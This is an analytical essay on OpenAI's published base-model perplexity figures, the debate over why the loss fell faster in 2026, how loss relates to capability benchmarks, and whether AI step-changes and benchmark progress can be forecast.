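On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. He wanted to persuade AI companies to use the measure in shared safety standards, including limits on development, and acknowledged that the disclosure would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The test text was OpenAI's internal code, which is useful because a model is unlikely to have seen it in training.

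*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the main loss values, which the table below converts to probabilities. The loss is an average of negative logarithms, so e^(−loss) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Equally likely options |
|---|---|---|---|
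| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 2.48 |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 2.14 |
| Start of the window for further "transformative capabilities" | 0.70 | 50% | 2.01 |
| End of that window | 0.68 | 51% | 1.97 |

The increase from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so it compounds over longer texts. Over 100 tokens of code, perhaps ten lines, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about 3.3 million times higher than GPT-4 does (e^(100 × 0.15)). It can also compress the same code into about 16% fewer bits.

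The improvement might be larger still if one counts only the loss that a model could in principle avoid. Nobody knows the lowest loss possible on OpenAI's code. If it were 0.5, the avoidable loss would have fallen from 0.41 to 0.26, more than a third. If it were 0.6, the avoidable loss would have fallen by about half.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that Pachocki linked the values to abilities, starting with fluent conversation for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT. These links are observations made after the fact.

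### Seven years of progress in one

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a bend in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model, so the steeper line depends on the few models that OpenAI released during 2026.

The fall of 0.15, from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, would have taken 6.8 years at the old rate and takes slightly less than one year at the new rate.

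However, the old rate averages two different periods. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by less than 0.09 between March 2022, when the first GPT-3.5 models appeared, and February 2026. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for 0.08 of that and took about a year. The loss then hardly moved for almost three years, apart from GPT-4.5. If the comparison starts with GPT-4, the old rate is close to zero, so the ratio of the new rate to the old becomes very large. The 2026 rate is only about twice the rate in the year before GPT-4. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

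The figure of nearly seven years is therefore calculated correctly, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI did seven years of normal research in one. For most of the earlier period, the company was applying new post-training to base models that predicted text about as well as GPT-4.

### Could the break be an artefact?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve partly reflects how it was measured. One of his objections, which Ivanov takes up, is that OpenAI tests its models on code. Developers have emphasized code more in recent training, so a newer model may predict code much better without improving as much at anything else. OpenAI's models may also have written some of the company's recent software, and such code might be unusually easy for later models to predict.

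Ivanov's data make it unlikely that code explains the whole break, but it could well explain part of it. He measured the perplexity of open models on three mixtures of text, one of web pages, one of code and one of miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. Results on the three mixtures correlated strongly, so a base model that predicted code well usually predicted the rest well too. But each mixture combined three datasets, and the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. OpenAI's internal code is a single dataset, and the open models came from companies that may have changed their training data less abruptly than OpenAI did in 2026.

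The tokenizer is a smaller worry. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and OpenAI switched to another, with about twice the vocabulary, for GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a measured loss of 0.91 would equal about 0.86 under the old one. In that case, OpenAI's base models improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the curve shows, and the contrast with 2026 is exaggerated. A tokenizer change could explain the fall in 2026 itself only if OpenAI switched again, to a tokenizer that divides text into more tokens.

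OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small, but random error is still unlikely to have produced a fall of 0.15 in loss. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the sample contains the equivalent of only 40,000 independent tokens, the standard error is 2/√40,000, or 0.01. The comparison between models should be even more precise, because they are all tested on the same code and tend to have high loss on the same passages. A small sample is more of a problem if it is unrepresentative, for instance because most of it comes from a few projects.

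Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact, though he considers it possible. The strongest evidence for his view is Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December. METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test data, so their losses can't be compared directly, but an error in OpenAI's sample or tokenizer could not have affected Anthropic's curve. A shift towards more code in training could in principle have affected both curves.

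### Why the loss fell faster

OpenAI may simply have caught up. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that public information already explains most of the break and that METR should have discussed this. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it had a new base model, code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Once OpenAI had fixed the problems, it could apply its accumulated improvements together and use the computing power it had acquired in the meantime. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest runs take three to four months, so there was time for one or more larger runs, possibly overlapping. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers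 it the explanation that any alternative must improve on.

A backlog could be large enough to explain the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI lowered its loss by 0.08 in about a year. Two years at that rate would lower it by 0.16, almost exactly the size of the fall. The comparison is loose, because progress normally gets harder as the loss falls.

METR suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's trends may have changed by different amounts in 2026 partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before then, whereas Anthropic's had kept falling. This also fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up, since a company that has stalled should speed up more when it recovers than one that never stalled. But catching up at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster.

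Larger training runs probably contributed to the gains at both companies, but they are unlikely to explain all of them. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, lowering the loss by 0.15 at this scale would take a far greater increase in computing power than any company has managed. The formula's constants come from different text and an older training method, so the exact figure doesn't apply to OpenAI's code, but the gap is large enough to suggest that better methods and data mattered a lot. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research has come from using computing power more efficiently rather than from having more of it. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training operations instead of dates. This would separate the two effects, because better methods would lower the loss at a given amount of computing power.

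The most consequential explanation is that AI systems have started to speed up AI research. METR's staff estimated that Anthropic's progress on its own capability index had roughly doubled in pace, and *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) attributes a speed-up of about two times to the additional research labour that AI provides. If OpenAI's researchers received the same help, it could explain a doubling in the rate at which loss falls, but not an increase of four to ten times. A doubling would be enough to explain the whole difference between 2026 and the year before GPT-4.

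The evidence for this doubling is also open to other readings. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. In a comment on this assessment, added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist looks at each company's ECI scores separately. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while the slope of Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why the second change should need a new explanation, if Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

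This argument is about capability scores. It can't explain a fall in pre-training loss, because reinforcement learning barely affects that loss. But it is a useful warning against attributing each acceleration to whatever was new at the time. In 2024 nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents weren't good enough yet.

On present evidence, recovery from a stall probably explains the largest part of OpenAI's break, with larger runs and some help from AI adding to it. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the loss should keep falling quickly or even fall faster. OpenAI's next few base models should help to distinguish between these explanations, particularly if it also discloses how much computing power each one used.

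### Loss as a guide to ability

Loss tracked ability poorly during OpenAI's flat period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart. In those years models learned to solve contest mathematics problems and to complete programming tasks that take people hours. Progress on the ECI began to accelerate in 2024, while OpenAI's base models were not improving. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons, beginning in October 2024.

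Anthropic's experience was similar. Techkoll reports Kaplan's finding that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI and other measures with almost no change in loss. He concludes that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan, whose 2020 paper established the scaling laws, still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

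GPT-4.5 is an example of this within one company. Until 2026, it predicted OpenAI's code better than the base models of the regular GPT-5 series did. OpenAI still replaced it with GPT-5, which had been trained to reason and was more useful for most practical purposes despite its higher loss.

One reason is that thinking does not lower a model's loss. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, which is calculated from loss. This makes sense for much of the test text. For example, a programmer's next variable name is partly a matter of taste, so a model can't work it out by reasoning. Reasoning often does help a model solve a mathematics problem. Loss therefore measures what a model can do in a single step, while reasoning models get much of their ability from combining many steps.

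Ivanov tried to measure how much loss leaves out. He took 19 open reasoning models whose ECI scores and base models were both available, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He then adjusted each base model's log-perplexity for differences in tokenizers and fitted a simple equation:

predicted ECI = a − b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date in years)

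The constant b measures how much a better base model helps, and c measures how much scores rise each year among models whose bases predict text equally well. Ivanov estimated c at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best ECI score among open models rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, with a 90% interval of 11.6 to 14.9. By this estimate, about half of that progress (6.9 of 13.3 points a year) would continue if pre-training loss stayed constant.

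The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, so loss is evidently a good guide to ability when combined with the release date, though OpenAI's history shows how misleading it can be on its own. If two models were trained at about the same time with similar post-training, the one with the lower loss is probably more capable. Comparing the losses of models released three years apart means little, because at Ivanov's rate scores would rise about 21 points in that time even if loss didn't change. That is slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the ECI.

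The release date is a proxy for many factors in this equation. Newer models had more reinforcement learning, often wrote longer chains of thought, and may have learned from the output of stronger closed models. Their developers also had more time to train for the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks. Ivanov's method can't separate these factors, and only some of them would continue at the same pace without better base models. If reinforcement learning works best when a base model already succeeds occasionally, as the earlier experiments on RLVR suggest, then a long halt in pre-training could eventually slow the other half of progress too.

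The sample is also small. Ivanov left out one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not fit on his machine. Reasonable changes to the method made little difference to the estimate. More drastic changes, such as using only one company's models, moved it further, but it stayed within the error bars of each test.

A model with high loss can also be highly capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still have any level of ability. No developer would build this by accident, but a company that wanted to hide its progress could try something subtler.

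### Why capability indices show no matching break

If a lower loss makes models more capable, a sudden improvement in loss should produce a sudden improvement in benchmark scores. METR looked for one in the ECI and in its own METR Capability Index (MCI), but neither has a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on publicly available models, had already used the MCI. Its full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure", which also refer to these capabilities.

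METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered an explanation in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that models differ in how well the base model predicts the next token and in how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens to solve a problem. Models can write as much as they need on the ECI and the MCI, so these scores reflect both abilities. The balance between these abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

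An invented example shows how this could hide a break. Suppose that better prediction from pre-training added 2 points to a model's score in 2025 and better use of output tokens added 12, and that in 2026 they added 9 and 5. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, even though the gains from pre-training had more than quadrupled.

This explains the three flat years well, because OpenAI was making rapid progress with reasoning models at the time. It explains 2026 less well. For the index to stay on a straight line, gains from better use of tokens must have slowed at about the same time as gains from prediction sped up, and by a similar amount. That could have happened if OpenAI moved staff and computing power from post-training back to pre-training, but such a close match would still be something of a coincidence. The researchers present the idea only as a possible explanation, and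 METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

A testable consequence is that OpenAI's scores on problems where models must answer at once, without written working, should have started rising faster in 2026, in line with the change in its loss. If they didn't, either the loss data or the assumption that lower loss brings greater ability is probably wrong.

Simpler explanations may also be enough. The ECI trend usually means the best score from any company, while the break is sharpest in OpenAI's loss. By nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic's faster pace since late 2025 has let it catch up with OpenAI and take the lead on the index. While another company is ahead, OpenAI can improve a great deal without moving the leading score much. The ECI is also noisy enough that even a near-doubling in the rate of progress might take about a year to confirm, and less than a year has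 passed since February. Finally, loss and ability need not move in proportion. Du and colleagues found that some abilities do not improve at all until the loss falls below a threshold, and a broad index might include few tasks whose threshold lies between 0.9 and 0.76. For example, OpenAI reports its most dramatic gains at that level on open problems in mathematics, which most benchmarks do not contain.

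### The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as models reach a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, a developer would need about five months to get from 0.76 to 0.70 and about six to get from 0.76 to 0.68. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, it would need 2.7 and 3.6 years. The date is therefore much more uncertain than the range of losses suggests, because it depends on whether the fall in 2026 was a recovery or a new trend.

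The window includes 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. That loss equals an average of one bit per token, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely options. There is no reason to expect anything special at this loss, since the loss per token depends on the tokenizer.

Past results give the forecast some support. OpenAI has several times seen new abilities appear as loss fell to a new level, and its researchers may have seen early results from the internal model that Pachocki included in his data. But GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are a clear counterexample to any simple rule linking loss to ability. They had similar losses, and nobody reported that GPT-4.5 could do what GPT-5.5 did a year later. A low loss may be necessary for certain abilities, but the finished model also needs suitable post-training and enough computing power to make use of its base model.

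Pachocki's forecast gave a range of losses but did not specify which abilities models would gain. "Transformative" could describe advances in biology, in the design of new training methods or in something no benchmark covers, so almost any impressive result from a model with a loss of 0.69 would seem to confirm the forecast. To make it testable, OpenAI would have to publish a list of tasks that its models with a loss of 0.76 cannot do, and state which of them it expects a model with a loss of 0.70 to complete.

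## The argument that the next step-change cannot be predicted

Pachocki gave a range of losses at which he expects new abilities, but he did not name the abilities. Some people doubt that anyone could do better, because they think step-changes are unpredictable by nature. Their reasons add up to an argument with five premises:

1. Large steps come from methods that are new or that someone has newly made to work.
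2. Researchers find out whether a method works at full scale only by trying it.
3. Even a known improvement in loss does not tell them which abilities will follow.
4. Describing a discovery fully in advance amounts to making it.
5. People promote many candidates at once, and in hindsight they remember the winner.

If all five are true, it seems to follow that nobody can predict the next step-change, but a partial prediction can still be useful. Someone who doesn't know what the next important method will be may know roughly how often such methods arrive, or how well models will probably score in a year.

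### Do large steps need new methods?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes Interconnects, makes this argument about continual learning, in which a model would keep improving from experience after its release. Lambert thinks continual learning would require an algorithmic innovation far less predictable than reasoning models were, and calls such breakthroughs "by their nature unpredictable". Lambert also calls it "a dice roll" to try to build true continual learning on top of existing language models.

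Lambert applied this to only some kinds of progress. He expected developers to keep making gains by applying reinforcement learning to more data and subjects, without any major new algorithm. He was less sure, and slightly pessimistic, about training models on tasks that take hours or days to produce any feedback.

Hindsight probably explains part of the contrast with reasoning models. Chain of thought looked promising beforehand, but many researchers backed process reward models, which turned out to work less well than simpler methods. A forecaster in 2023 could easily have chosen the right direction and the wrong method. If somebody makes continual learning work, it may look just as obvious afterwards.

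None of the three past step-changes depended on a new idea. GPT-3 was a larger GPT-2, the method behind ChatGPT was five years old, and the ingredients of o1 had been public for about two years. The premise is true only if "newly made to work" covers old methods applied with far more computing power or skill. That broad reading weakens the argument, because anyone can list known methods that developers have not yet applied in this way.

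Combinations of known methods can still cause large surprises. In mid-2022 Google's Minerva raised the best score on MATH, a benchmark of contest problems, from about 7% to 50%. Google had trained a large language model further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, let it write out its reasoning, and taken the most common of many answers. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, points out that skilled forecasters who did not yet know of Minerva gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%.

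### What small trials can settle

Large companies choose their methods by testing ideas on small models, dropping most of them and spending heavily on the few that look good. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from far smaller models, so loss, at least, can be estimated without a full-scale run.

A trial does not have to be very reliable to be worth running. Suppose a company has 100 ideas, of which 10 would work at full scale. In a small trial, 8 of those 10 pass, but so do 18 of the 90 that would fail. Most of the 26 ideas that pass will still fail at full scale, but 31% will work, about three times the original share of 10%.

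Small trials can also make a good method look useless. A researcher who tried RLVR on hard problems with a weak base model would see no improvement, but the same method might work well on a base model from two years later. Anyone who relies on small trials therefore has to keep retesting ideas that failed, and a published failure is weak evidence about whether the method would work on a larger model.

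A model's capabilities can remain uncertain even after pre-training ends. Lambert notes that the original GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 both needed a lot of post-training, which made their final performance very hard to predict.

The premise fits outsiders much better than insiders. People inside OpenAI had evidence for the method behind o1 while everyone else was guessing from a code name, Q*. According to Lambert, OpenAI prepared the first reasoning examples for o1 carefully, which took so long that rumours about the early experiments got out. The press reported the rumours in November 2023, about ten months before OpenAI announced o1.

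### From a lower loss to new abilities

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of loss. The remark is about what a better model will be able to do, whatever method produced it.

This is a strong claim, but it applies only to predicting the loss at which an ability will appear. OpenAI kept its models' losses secret until November 2026, so outsiders could not have made that prediction even if they had known exactly what was coming. They could have predicted the date instead, and forecasting contests gave them many chances to do so.

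Yudkowsky is right that researchers can't yet calculate from a model's loss which skills it will have. Experiments on emergence have found thresholds only after models had crossed them. But a forecaster can sometimes estimate a useful minimum by combining the strengths of existing models. In July 2022, Steinhardt argued that adding Minerva's strengths to Chinchilla's would give a score of 74.2% on MMLU. The median forecast for June 2023 on the forecasting platform Hypermind was only 72.5%. Steinhardt called that forecast too low, and GPT-4 later beat it easily.

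### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the most general form of the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was arguing against historicism, the belief that scientific laws make it possible to predict the course of history, and he found this belief above all in Marxism. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the reasoning from Popper's preface. Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history by those methods, so the historicists' project fails.

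Popper defended the crucial step by writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had fully understood how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Popper admitted that this argument was not a proof, but said he had one in separate work, which appeared in 1982. The proof was meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a "calculating machine", can predict its own future results.

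For AI, this means that a researcher who could write down the next important algorithm in full, and show that it would work, would already have found it. That is correct, but it rules out very little. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper has made his premise true by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later but don't know now, then nobody has it now, but people may still be able to predict, at least in part, what others will come to accept. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, which is true but doesn't show that any such questions are on the exam.

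Mises Wire also mentions, but doesn't rely on, a simpler reply: early in the twentieth century, some people foresaw television without knowing how to build it. For AI this reply is the more useful of the two, since most people who ask about the next step-change want to know what models will do, not how the training algorithm will work. Mathematics provides even clearer cases, because anyone could state precisely what a solution to a famous open problem had to prove and then estimate when AI would find one. Many of these estimates were badly wrong, but better ones were logically possible.

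Popper's argument also concerns what a predictor can know about its own future results, whereas somebody already knows much of what the public will learn next year. One entrant in two forecasting contests, commenting on Steinhardt's review, said they declined to answer the question about MMLU after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Other forecasters did not have the score because OpenAI kept it secret.

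Popper himself accepted conditional predictions, which have the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he considered these typical of science. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, whereas human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. A scaling law is also a conditional prediction, since it holds only if the developer keeps to a given training method.

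The slope of the ECI is what Popper called a trend. He warned against confusing trends with laws, because a trend can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. For AI, those conditions include growing budgets for computing power and a steady supply of new methods. Popper accepted that trends can be useful in practice, but his warning is a reason to ask what keeps them going.

### Many candidates and one winner

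Suppose 20 research directions each have a public advocate, and one of those directions produces the next step-change. Its advocate will look far-sighted, although the advocates as a group were right only 5% of the time. Anyone who judges from that person's old blog posts will greatly overestimate how predictable the step-change was.

A good way to pick the winner early would solve this problem. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) tested one possible signal. It calculated how improbable the abstracts of more than 2 million papers were under five open language models. The papers all came out just after the models' training data ended. Papers on journals' and magazines' lists of the year's breakthroughs had more improbable abstracts than average, as did papers that won awards.

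However, the most improbable papers were overrepresented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. In a sample of 8,005 conference papers, the correlation between improbability and reviewers' average rating was as low as 0.03 for one of the models. Improbability may therefore help someone find ideas with unusually uncertain prospects, but it is almost useless for predicting which will succeed.

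Writing a list beforehand is a fairer test of foresight than searching old posts. In July 2022, Steinhardt listed several ways in which scores on MATH might improve over the next year and estimated how much each would contribute. The best score rose to 69.6%, and most of the improvements he had listed occurred. But he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data, and had not considered that the next model to set a record might use far less mathematical text than Minerva. He had also expected chain-of-thought gains to come mostly from better prompting, but they probably came from training the model on its own worked solutions.

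This is encouraging for forecasts one year ahead. But the improvements all refined methods that already worked, so Steinhardt's success doesn't show that he could have identified a method that had not yet worked.

### Forecasting contests from 2021 to 2025

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reviewed a contest that his research group at Berkeley had started in August 2021. Professional forecasters on Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question. For June 2022, they expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The results were 50.3% and about 68%, both of which they had considered very unlikely. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video-recognition benchmark and somewhat slower on a benchmark of how well image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool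 them.

Minerva's result came out on the day the MATH question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast would have looked much better, so the apparent size of the error was partly luck. Steinhardt also considered whether the error came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a forecast could be. But he had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. Samotsvety had given only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

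Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. Steinhardt made his own for June 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle. Forecasters on another platform, Metaculus, did about as well, but the Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a bigger contest, in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests) took part in 2022. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what later happened.

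| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The four failures are not independent, because all four results depended on the general progress of language models. Anyone who underestimated that progress was likely to be wrong on all four. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so their errors do not simply reflect pessimism about technology. They expected far more progress than occurred in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and they expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, when it actually cost $7.50.

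By 2025, some forecasters were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people. Most were fairly junior, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value when the survey began or soon after | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts set the level of 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
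| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. But by then reasoning models had arrived, and the forecasters knew or soon learned o3's scores. They had to judge how far a method that clearly worked would go in a year, which is much easier than predicting the method itself.

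### Results from 2026

Forecasts for 2026 were much less accurate, particularly in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews the predictions Todd made in August 2025 for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, faster progress than most panellists expected. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The 421 people surveyed several months earlier had forecast this benchmark more accurately, probably because they already expected rapid progress.

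Programming scores followed the same pattern. Todd's forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 was well above the panel's average, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the benchmark's hard questions by 2030.

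The errors were greatest for unsolved mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

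Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". At least one prominent person therefore expected the result, though one correct forecast doesn't establish that Schmidt had a reliable method.

Even forecasts a few months ahead fell behind progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents forecast the longest tasks that models would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured on METR's scale by how long the tasks take humans. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

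### Were the errors mostly in one direction?

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress in AI capabilities the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd finds that company leaders were the main group to predict faster progress than occurred, and they were off only slightly. A listener would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

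*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. For example, they had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Forecasters have therefore erred in both directions, but they overestimated progress only when they started from an unusually aggressive scenario.

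Todd suggests two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can grow. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who adds 2 points every six months will expect 10% after another year and a half, while one who doubles the score each time will expect 32%. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, but on a new and difficult benchmark, assuming they will double often gives the more accurate forecast.

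A forecaster could now correct for this by shifting every estimate towards faster progress. That would have improved the forecasts in most of these contests, but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and *AI 2027*. It also would not help predict which method will come next, because it adjusts only the pace.

### Extending trends

The most practical objection to the five-premise argument is that simple extrapolation often works. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that continued the existing trend. The formula did well partly because some questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, so its success is weaker evidence about forecasting AI than it first appears.

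AI's progress at forecasting is a better example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* compared language models with superforecasters on Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Superforecasters led by 0.017, or about a year of progress by language models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, writes that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reported that AI forecasters now equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions. It is still unknown how well this skill carries over to other kinds of question.

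Extrapolation can't predict a step-change, because a step-change is by definition a departure from the trend. It works well when such departures are rare or small, or when several of them average out into a steady line. Its success is good evidence that forecasters can predict a general index a year or two ahead without knowing how developers will reach that score. But they must still choose which trend to extend. In early 2025 Todd had two to choose from, and the choice made a large difference.

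### Counting past steps

Another approach is to estimate how often step-changes happen. If they arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

If GPT-3, ChatGPT and reasoning models each count as a step-change, there have been three in the 6.6 years since May 2020, or 0.45 a year. At that rate, the chance of another within two years is about 60%. But three events are very little evidence, and a 90% interval for the rate gives probabilities from about 22% to 90%.

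The count is also open to dispute. The period begins with GPT-3, which guarantees at least one step, so it would be fairer to start the period just after GPT-3 and count two. ChatGPT was mainly a surge in use, and leaving it out as well reduces the count to one and the two-year probability to 26%. The rate may be changing too. Lambert assumed that finding a breakthrough would require human ingenuity, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. If it becomes as good at inventing training methods, steps could come faster.

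One reader of Steinhardt's first review proposed instead building a base rate for benchmarks by recording how fast scores rise after a new test appears. The reader cited LAMBADA, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The best score on MATH later rose by a similar amount, from 6.9% to 50.3%, in less than a year. A forecaster who had collected many such histories would at least have given a wider range in 2021.

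### Method, timing, size and abilities

Specialists can only partly predict which method will bring the next step-change. They can draw up a good list of candidates, and Steinhardt's experience suggests they can judge refinements of working methods fairly well a year ahead. But they have no proven way to tell which of the ideas that have not yet worked will succeed. Popper's argument rules out only a complete description of the method in advance, which few forecasters need.

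Outsiders can't predict the timing of the next step-change with any precision. Counting past steps gives them only a very uncertain probability, and their dates for specific milestones have been wrong by years or even decades. Assuming that AI will outperform strong professionals in all mainly non-physical work this century, the median expert in the 2026 LEAP survey expected it to do so by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Insiders are in a much better position because they may know about a promising experiment months before it becomes public.

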